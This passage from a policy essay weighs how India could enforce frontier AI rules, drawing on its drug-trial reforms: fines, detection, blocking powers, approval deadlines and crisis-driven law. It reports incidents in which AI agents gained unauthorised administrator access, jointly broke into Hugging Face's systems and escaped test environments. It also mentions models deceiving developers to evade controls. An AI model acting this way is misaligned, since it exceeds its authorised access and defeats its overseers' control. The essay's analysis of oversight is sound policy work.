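| First violation | $1 million | $250,000 | About 4 hours |
| Later violation | $3 million | $750,000 | About 13 hours |
| Fine needed to cancel the gain in the example | $16.7 million | $4.2 million | About 3 days |

An earlier text of the law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), allowed fines of up to $10 million for some violations, which would not have been enough in this example either. A fixed maximum also matters less as a company grows. A developer with a hundred times the threshold revenue would earn $1 million in about ten minutes. A fine set as a share of revenue would avoid this problem, and in this example it would have to be about 3.3% of annual revenue.

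The calculation overstates the developer's gain because it counts revenue rather than profit. It also leaves out lost customers. A bank might drop a supplier that had lied about its tests, and the developer could fear that more than any fine. But customers can react only if they hear about the breach, so an Indian regulator should publish each finding in detail. CDSCO did not do this when it cancelled the registrations of seven ethics committees.

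### Finding the breach

A detection rate of 25% is too low an estimate for some breaches and probably too high for others. Anyone can check whether a developer has published its safety framework, but it is much harder for outsiders to discover whether its staff followed it.

AI developers can miss what their own models are doing. Ravindran and Joshi describe how AI agents at a leading laboratory gained administrator access within six weeks during a training run, which staff noticed only when the agents crashed a server. In a later evaluation, about 700 agents jointly broke into Hugging Face's systems in around five days. The laboratory needed about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to fully understand what had happened, so a regulator relying on the laboratory's reports could not have understood it sooner.

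The legal definition of an incident also affects detection. In New York, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death or injury, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, yet a developer's lawyers could argue that such an attack fell outside the definition. India could instead require a report whenever a model gains access to a system that its developer did not authorise it to use. Engineers could determine whether this had happened without first estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

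Employees can also reveal breaches. FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* notes that California's frontier AI law strongly protects whistleblowers. India would need to similarly protect people working for its own developers and evaluators, since the resident doctor who tried to expose the Indore trials lost his post. It cannot easily protect an engineer in California, so it should favour rules whose breaches can be detected from India. For example, the IndiaAI Safety Institute could test the public version of a model and compare the results with those the developer published.

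Before 2013, CDSCO carried out fewer than one routine inspection for every hundred trial permissions. A large fine would have done little to deter sponsors who were so unlikely to face an inspection.

### The powers India already has

India has no frontier AI law, but the government already has some power over foreign developers:

| Power | What officials can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking under the Information Technology Act | Order internet companies to cut off public access | Covers national security, public order and a few similar grounds |
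| Platform liability under the same Act | Hold a careless platform liable for what its users post | May not cover what a model writes |
| Data protection law | Fine a company up to 250 crore rupees (about $26 million) | Covers only personal data, and not until May 2027 |
| Industry regulators | Set conditions for banks and other firms that use AI | Bind developers only through their customers |
| Public purchasing | Require test results before the government buys a model | Leaves private use alone |

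The blocking power is the strongest. Section 69A, reproduced in the Income Tax Department's *Power to issue directions for blocking for public access*, lets the central government order an agency or an online intermediary to block public access to information on any computer. An intermediary that refuses can face up to seven years in prison. The grounds are India's sovereignty, defence, security and foreign relations, public order, and preventing people from inciting related crimes. These would probably cover a model that helped attack the payment system, but not one that gave women worse loan terms. A developer's refusal to share test results would also be a weak reason for an order.

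Platform liability is less useful. NeGD's *The Information Technology Act 2000*, a guide from a government digital agency, explains that an intermediary that neglects its legal duties loses its protection from liability for other people's information. That is a serious threat to a site that carries millions of users' posts. But a chatbot composes its own answers, and the government has said that whether a chatbot counts as a platform depends on the service, so some developers may have no such protection to lose.

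The data protection law has the best-designed penalties. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) covers companies that process data abroad to offer goods or services to people in India. The Data Protection Board can summon witnesses and demand documents, as a civil court can. When it sets a fine, it must consider whether the company gained from the breach and whether the amount will deter others. The highest fine, for failing to protect data against a breach, would cost about $6.6 million on average at the assumed 25% detection rate, which is more than the $4.2 million gain in the New York example. On the matters it covers, India's privacy law could therefore deter a developer of that size better than New York's frontier AI law.

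The Act covers few of the dangers frontier testers look for. A chatbot could help someone make a pathogen without misusing anybody's personal data. The Act also exempts data that people have made public themselves, which would include many of the posts developers collect for training. The Board can accept a company's promise to change its conduct instead of pursuing the case, so the highest fine may be rare.

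### Companies with no office in India

Indian law may apply to a foreign developer that trains its models abroad, sells them online and keeps no staff or money in India. Indian Kanoon's *Section 75 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* extends the Act to offences committed abroad by people of any nationality, if they involve a computer or network in India. But officials would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with nothing in the country to seize.

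Powers that apply to people or companies in India are the most likely to work. An Indian internet provider has to obey a blocking order, wherever the developer is. The data protection law uses the threat of blocking to support its fines. Once the Board has penalised a company in two or more instances, it can advise the government to block the company's service. This gives a developer that wants to keep its Indian customers a reason to pay the first fine.

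Blocking an AI model would hurt Indian businesses that had built products on it, so developers may doubt that the government would go through with it. A block would also not stop people from using open-weight models they had already downloaded. The threat would be more believable if officials could take milder steps first, such as barring new customers or suspending a model's use in government.

The Reserve Bank of India could also enforce AI rules through banks, by telling them to buy AI services only from developers that supply a recent test report and promise to report incidents. Its inspectors would almost certainly notice a missing report because they could check the bank's own files. A developer that refused would lose the contracts immediately, without a court having to fine it abroad.

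India could also require the largest developers to appoint a legal representative in the country, as officials advise foreign trial sponsors to do, and to deposit money against future fines. Soumen Mandal of Counterpoint Research suggested in Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026) that companies name the people responsible for AI risks. Officials could question the representative, though a junior employee with no authority over releases would be of little use.

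### Would developers withhold their models?

In June 2026, Indians lost access to two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when Anthropic shut them down in response to American export controls rather than any Indian rule. The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed officials had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Two weeks later, IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners".

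Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*, reported that S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, had raised the matter with American officials in Washington and said they had assured India that they would not cut off access to technology already provided. He described this as an oral understanding, and it would not oblige anyone to provide the next model. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, described Indian proposals for a $5 billion annual fund and greater use of open-source models. Both would reduce the damage from a future cut-off by Washington or a developer.

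Indian rules might also lead an AI developer to stay away, as some drug trial sponsors did after 2013. A sponsor could recruit patients in another country, whereas a developer that left India would lose its Indian customers without gaining any elsewhere. But those customers might bring in little revenue, especially if most used a free version. The developer would probably stay as long as it expected to earn more in India than it spent on compliance.

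India can keep that cost low by accepting the safety framework and incident procedures a developer has already written for New York and asking only for extra tests in Indian languages. Confusion and delay seem to have driven away more drug trials than the protections did, so clear duties and short deadlines would probably matter more to developers than the number of rules.

Developers could also launch models late in India or leave out the most capable features. The greatest harm might be to people defending computer systems. The Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a small number of Indian organisations gained access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws, through a programme that had already found over 10,000 worldwide. If Indian rules kept such a model out of the country, attackers elsewhere might still have it while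 Indian banks did not. New York's law avoids part of this problem because it does not treat a model as deployed when outsiders receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. India should copy that exception and extend it to approved security work.

### Rules for models or rules for uses

In the September debate in Business Standard, Srinivas Padmanabhuni wanted a regulator that could demand tests and delay releases, while Chetan Mangalwedhe wanted binding rules only for uses such as credit and hiring.

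Rules on how AI is used are easier to enforce. A lender has a licence, an office and records in India, so a regulator can discover a breach and punish it. Such rules also suit India because it mostly uses other countries' models. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts said that wider adoption and its consequences were a more immediate concern for India than frontier AI.

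Rules for models place the duty on the company that can fix the problem. A lender can stop using a model that discriminates, but it cannot repair one that breaks out of its test environment. Frontier models can also harm India even if none are trained there, since a hacker can attack an Indian bank with a model that no Indian company uses.

Srikanth Velamakanni, who chairs the technology industry association Nasscom and runs the AI company Fractal, told Business Standard that voluntary measures were "necessary but woefully insufficient". Industry associations more often argue for voluntary rules, but Velamakanni wanted binding ones. He pointed to medicines and aviation as industries where competent regulators had improved safety without stopping innovation. India's drug regulator fits this example poorly, because it had legal powers for years before it had the staff to use them well.

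Ganesh Gopalan, who runs the Indian AI company Gnani.ai, wanted global models to face the same rules as Indian ones. He has an obvious commercial interest, but if India wrote rules for all developers and could enforce them only against those with offices in India, it would put Indian companies at a disadvantage.

The government could combine the two approaches by enforcing some duties on developers through their Indian customers. Banks, hospitals and government departments would buy only from developers that had disclosed their tests and agreed to report incidents. This would not cover people who use a developer's chatbot directly. To protect them, India would need a narrow law that required the same disclosures from the largest developers and allowed officials to suspend a service for breaking it. Section 69A was not written for that purpose, and using it that way would invite the same legal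 objections as MeitY's March 2024 advisory.

Once India has people who can judge a model, the power to delay its release would mainly be useful for giving defenders time. During the delay, the developer should let Indian security teams use the model to test their own systems.

### When the regulator does not reply

If India gives a regulator the power to hold back a model, it must also decide what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. Under the drug trial rules, as amended in 2022, a sponsor can treat the regulator's silence past the deadline as permission. Copying this rule for AI would likewise protect small companies from long waits and press officials to work quickly.

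But an understaffed regulator would let most models through without examining them. Suppose it had ten testers in two teams of five, and each model took a team four weeks. It could examine 26 models a year. If developers submitted 60 new models and major updates, 34 of them, or 57%, would pass by default. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also submit its model when the regulator was busiest. These figures are invented, but any regulator that received more models than it could test would have the same problem.

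The regulator's silence should therefore never count as a finding that a model is safe. Developers could release most models after the deadline, but they would have to tell customers that the regulator had not examined the model and would stay fully liable for any harm. If the developer's own tests had found a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, silence should keep the model off the Indian market. The decision would then pass to a named senior official, who would have to give written reasons by a second deadline. The regulator should also be able to stop the clock only once to ask for more information, because repeated minor questions can make a deadline meaningless.

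New York avoids the problem by not requiring approval. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must file a statement about its ownership and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's running costs. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, about what a developer at the revenue threshold earns in a minute. The charge for running costs is the more useful idea for India. If the regulator could raise the charge as developers submitted more models, it could hire more testers instead of letting models through unexamined.

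## Regulating after a scandal

India has not yet written the law that would give officials most of these powers. It wrote its drug trial rules only after girls had died during the HPV vaccine project and the Supreme Court had lost patience with the health ministry. If India also waits for a scandal before writing an AI law, that law will probably have some of the same faults.

### Why disasters produce laws

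In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid, so its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test for toxicity, because the law did not require it. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, explains that officials could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an elixir, which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. The United States enacted a new drug law in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths.

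Congress had been arguing about reform for about five years before the deaths. By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their disagreements, but the bill had stalled. The deaths prompted Congress to pass it and to add a section on new drugs to prevent a repeat.

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, examine the same law. They call it a commonplace among scholars that new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals because an outraged public pushes politicians to act. They object that hardly anyone had tested this claim, and that seeing a law follow a disaster does not explain how the disaster led to the law.

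*Policy Shock* (2017) examined the second problem through ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in rich democracies. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures to reorganised institutions and stricter standards. In the closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) warn that the pattern of crisis followed by reform often fails. Mass shootings in the United States and Hurricane Katrina perhaps changed little, while the American acid rain programme of 1990 had no crisis behind it. They chose cases in which rules did follow, so the book is good evidence of how change happens but not of how often.

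Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists conditions that make a serious response more likely: the government already has a stalled reform, the harm is severe and has recognisable victims and villains, the public feels close to the harm, and several crises come in a row. India's drug trial scandals met all of these. Draft rules were waiting at the ministry, the victims included schoolgirls and gas survivors, many of the sponsors were foreign companies, and the HPV, Bhopal and Indore stories broke within about two years.

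AI may not meet the conditions under which a scandal leads to reform. A person who loses a loan because of a biased model may never find out, and the developer may have no office in India. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, adds that people judge an event against the risk they are used to, so a harm that grows slowly may never shock anyone. However, ministers decided in 2026 that India needed an AI law even though there had been no disaster in India, which is closer to the acid rain case.

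### How long India took

The HPV vaccine project is a reasonable starting point for timing India's response. Campaigners and experts sent the government a memorandum of concern in October 2009, according to *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*, and the government halted the project in April 2010. The first new trial rule became law on 30 January 2013, almost 34 months after the halt. The 2019 Rules, which consolidated the reform, came into force nearly nine years after the halt. Balleisen says such processes often take a decade or more.

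The compensation rule became law 27 days after the judges rejected the ministry's affidavit, but it had been a public draft since November 2011, and most of that time passed before the court applied pressure. Either the rule's faults were already in the draft and officials had 14 months to find them, or officials introduced them at the end.

Correcting the mistakes took much longer than the final rush:

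| Defect | Date issued | Date corrected | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation rule set no amount | January 2013 | December 2013 | 10 |
| Sponsors owed money if the drug failed or the participant received a placebo | January 2013 | December 2014 | 22 |
| Investigators had to film every participant's consent | November 2013 | July 2015 | 20 |
| No investigator could run more than three trials | July 2014 | August 2016 | 25 |

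The average is about 19 months. Three of the four corrections loosened the rules, and sponsors or investigators had wanted all three. Only the compensation formula addressed a complaint from activists, and their objection to who judges the cause of an injury remains unresolved. Companies have lawyers and associations that keep pressing for a correction, while the family of a dead participant usually deals with the rules only once.

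### What haste cost and what it gained

The most visible problem was bad drafting. *Disparate compensation policies for research related injury*, a comparison of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, describes India's 2013 rule as unique in covering injuries unrelated to the trial. Haste explains only part of the problem. The three-trial limit came 17 months after the first rules, when the regulator was not working to a deadline of a few weeks. A better explanation for several of the errors is that officials did not test the rules against enough ordinary cases before issuing them.

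The order on filming consent is a clearer example of haste. The DCGI took only 29 days to extend the court's arrangement for five trials to the whole country. *A Retrospective Study of Ethics Committee Monitoring Checklists of the Audiovisual Consent* wrongly attributes the nationwide requirement to the court. If researchers who studied the rule in practice could make this mistake, sponsors abroad were unlikely to be able to tell a judge's order from a regulator's reaction to it.

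That confusion did separate harm, because it affected companies that would have accepted the rules had they understood them. Pathan and colleagues blame poor communication by the regulator as well as unclear wording, and mention a widespread belief that India had banned trials. The uncertainty began earlier, when the government halted the HPV project and also stopped vaccination in every other trial of an HPV vaccine. One of these trials was comparing two doses with three and had recruited 17,729 of a planned 20,000 girls. *Vaccine efficacy against persistent human papillomavirus (HPV) 16/18 infection at 10 years* reports that it became an observational study by default, because researchers could no longer give the assigned doses.

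The third problem was that officials concentrated on the immediate scandal. The new rules dealt with signatures, crowded schedules and unexplained deaths, but they left sponsors free to pay doctors directly, and the Indore arrangement reappeared in Ahmedabad. Officials also gave more attention to seven deaths in the HPV project, which were probably unrelated to the vaccine, than to the tens of thousands of Indian women who die of cervical cancer each year. The reaction to the project may have harmed far more people than the project did. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* links the scare to India's decision not to recommend the vaccine for general use. By 2024 fewer than 1% of Indian girls had received a dose, although India has almost a quarter of the world's cervical cancer deaths. Price and supply probably mattered too, because the national programme was planned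 to start when an Indian-made vaccine arrived.

Despite these costs, India got its reform. The best evidence of what might have happened without the rush is the rule on registering CROs, which the ministry left out in early 2013 and finished only in 2024. The comparison is imperfect, because CROs may have seemed less urgent than injured patients. But if the compensation rule had taken as long, families would have had no specific right to payment until the mid-2020s. A flawed right that officials partly repaired after 22 months was much better than that.

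### The risk of writing AI rules early

Officials who write rules before a scandal have more time, but they know less about what will go wrong. MeitY's first AI advisory, in December 2023, was about deepfakes. A law drafted then would probably have been about deepfakes too, and would have done little to address the events of 2026, when AI agents escaped their test environments and officials began to worry about encryption.

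Early rules can also write an immature test into law. If an act requires developers to pass a particular hacking test, they will train for it, and the government will find it awkward to admit later that passing proves little. Numerical thresholds can also become outdated. New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model at that threshold with an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ calculations, and the law would not cover the new model.

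India's record of correcting mistakes makes this worse. Developers replace their models within months, so a mistake that took 19 months to fix could affect several generations of models. MeitY did withdraw its March 2024 demand for permission within two weeks, but officials would find it harder to change a binding rule, particularly one whose faults hurt people without lobbyists.

Waiting for a scandal before regulating AI carries a larger risk than drug regulators usually face, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. The first scandal could involve a model that remains available however good the new rules are. This favours acting early on rules that do not depend on mature tests, and being more patient with those that do.

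### Getting ready

The cheapest preparation is a draft bill that officials have tried out. After a scandal, legislatures tend to pass whatever draft already exists, even if it addresses a different problem. After the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad, the United States passed a drug bill in 1962 that was already pending. *Two thalidomide disasters*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the law's main changes concerned whether drugs work, though the disaster was about safety, which the FDA had been checking since 1938. This criticism is a little unfair, because the law also strengthened consent and oversight in drug research. But if MeitY has only a deepfake bill ready when hackers use an AI model to shut down a bank, Parliament may well pass the deepfake bill.

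Regulators can test a draft rule by applying it to real cases. The health ministry would have quickly found the fault in its compensation rule by applying the rule to an ordinary trial of a lung cancer drug. MeitY could test a draft reporting rule on the attack on Hugging Face by asking who would have had to report the attack to Indian officials, by what date, and whether officials would have learned of it before the press did.

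Incident reporting should come before licensing. A developer can report that its model entered somebody else's network even if experts disagree about how to test for that ability. The reports would help officials see which rules they need and catch harms that build up too slowly to cause a scandal, but somebody has to read them. *Policy Shock* recommends standing expert agencies to investigate crises, and Balleisen gives the US National Transportation Safety Board and the Dutch Safety Board as models. The HPV inquiry had a conflict of interest. A permanent team there would have declared its interests before anybody knew which company it would investigate. Such a team should report to Parliament as well as to MeitY, because MeitY also funds Indian models.

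India could then add duties in stages as its officials become able to enforce them:

| When the stage begins | What the largest developers must do |
|---|---|
| The law takes effect | Report incidents, publish test results and name a representative in India |
| The IndiaAI Safety Institute has tested several models and published the results | Give Indian testers access before release |
| An agreed trigger occurs | Delay a release if officials order it with written reasons |

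Tying the second stage to the institute's published work would stop the government from demanding access it could not use. It could also give a reluctant ministry an excuse never to fund the institute, so the law should also set a deadline for the second stage.

Triggers are harder to choose. Chetan Mangalwedhe suggested two in Business Standard: an Indian laboratory training at frontier scale, and a deployed system causing systemic harm in India. Officials could measure the first fairly easily, especially as the IndiaAI Mission subsidises much of the computing that Indian developers use. That trigger would be sensible for inspecting laboratories and training records, which Indian officials can do only in India, but poor for everything else, because a foreign model can damage an Indian hospital just as badly.

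The second trigger is effectively a scandal too, and it would lead to disputes over whether a harm was "systemic" and whether the AI had caused it, much like the disputes over which trial deaths counted. Numerical thresholds would help, such as an AI system interrupting digital payments for six hours or wrongly denying a public service to 10,000 people. The law should also include a trigger that comes before any harm, such as a finding by a recognised institute that a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. For each trigger, a named official should have to decide within 30 days whether the event has occurred and publish the reasons, so that the government cannot simply ignore it.

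Every rule should also have a review date. Judge and Awrey (2024) propose a commission to review financial regulation every ten years, which would be much too slow for AI. If the health ministry had reviewed each trial rule after 12 months and acted at once, it would have corrected the clause on failed drugs 10 months sooner, the filming order 8 months sooner and the three-trial limit 13 months sooner. Reviewers should ask for evidence from the people the rule was meant to protect, because companies will send theirs without being asked.

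A review should also check whether officials have done what the rule requires. Vaishnav (2025), in *The Indian regulatory framework and the surge of unproven stem cell therapies*, notes that CDSCO told its zonal offices in 2013 to have trial sites inspected at least once a year. At VS Hospital, officers reportedly could not recall one routine inspection in four years. If the government misses a review date, the rule should stay in force, because letting it expire would repeat the mistake of treating a regulator's silence as permission.

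### Could a court supervise AI?

If the government does none of this, a petitioner may ask judges to step in, as Swasthya Adhikar Manch did over drug trials. The Supreme Court is still willing to intervene in this way. In May 2022 a charity, a doctors' ethics forum, a paediatrician and the parent of a treated child asked it to act against clinics that sold stem cell injections as a treatment for autism. Its judgment, reproduced in Supreme Court Observer's *Regulatory Framework for Stem Cell Research* (2026), came almost 45 months later, on 30 January 2026. The judges held that doctors may give these injections only in an approved trial or research study, and that a family's agreement to buy them was not valid consent because nobody could give the family adequate information about an unproven treatment.

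The government had known about the trade since at least 2017, when it gave the Lok Sabha a list of 59 providers of stem cell therapy but admitted that it kept no central count of cases. In March 2024, while the petition was pending, it dissolved the national committee that oversaw stem cell research and declared that the Department of Health Research would have no regulatory role. The judges replied that an executive order cannot limit the 2019 Rules, which make the Department responsible for overseeing ethics committees. They urged the government to pass a law creating a dedicated authority and requiring regular inspections and immediate interim compensation after an injury or death. The health ministry had dropped a similar compensation clause from its draft in 2018.

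The events that followed look much like those of 2013. On 30 July the judges found that the ministry's affidavit covered only one paragraph of their judgment and gave the ministry four more weeks (Telangana Today, *SC gives Centre 4 weeks to file report on stem cell therapy*, 2026). In September they asked for details of every approved or proposed trial of the therapy for autism, including how many patients each institution could take (Hindustan Times, *Supreme Court lens on stem cell therapy for autism*, 2026). The ministry's advisory to the states, dated 16 September, restated the existing rules (Prokerala, *Govt issues advisory to regulate stem cell therapy*, 2026). By 17 October the judges were ordering a government portal to register patients and a protocol on trials (Hindustan Times, *Supreme Court orders autism patients on stem cell therapy to register*, 2026).

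AI cases have also begun to reach Indian courts. The journalist Rajat Sharma and the lawyer Chaitanya Rohilla petitioned the Delhi High Court over deepfakes, and in November 2024 MeitY told the court it had set up a committee on them. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the same court over the use of its articles in training. These cases concern what AI models produce or copy. A petition about dangerous capabilities would be harder to bring until someone in India had been harmed by them.

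After an AI scandal, judges would also have fewer legal duties to enforce. In both the trials case and the stem cell case, judges could hold officials to legal duties they were neglecting, but no Indian statute requires anybody to test a frontier model. Judges have sometimes filled such a gap. In 1997 the Supreme Court wrote binding guidelines on sexual harassment at work, which applied until Parliament passed a law in 2013. But those guidelines covered how to handle complaints, which most workplaces can do. A judge who wrote a testing standard for AI would face the same difficulty as the judges who wrote the three tests for drug trials, with even less settled science to rely on.

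The stem cell judgment suggests a more modest route. The judges treated guidelines from the government's medical research council as evidence of what a careful doctor does, though these are not binding on their own. A court could similarly use the India AI Governance Guidelines against a company in a negligence case, but their principles are too general to decide many cases. If the IndiaAI Safety Institute published specific advice, such as which checks a bank should make before it lets an AI agent move money, a judge could compare the bank's conduct with that advice.

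If courts supervised AI regulation after a serious incident, they would start by establishing the facts, as in the drug trials case. Judges would probably ask MeitY which models officials had tested, what incidents companies had reported and who had investigated them. Without a testing team or a reporting rule, the ministry could only file the kind of thin affidavit that judges rejected in January 2013 and criticised again in July 2026.
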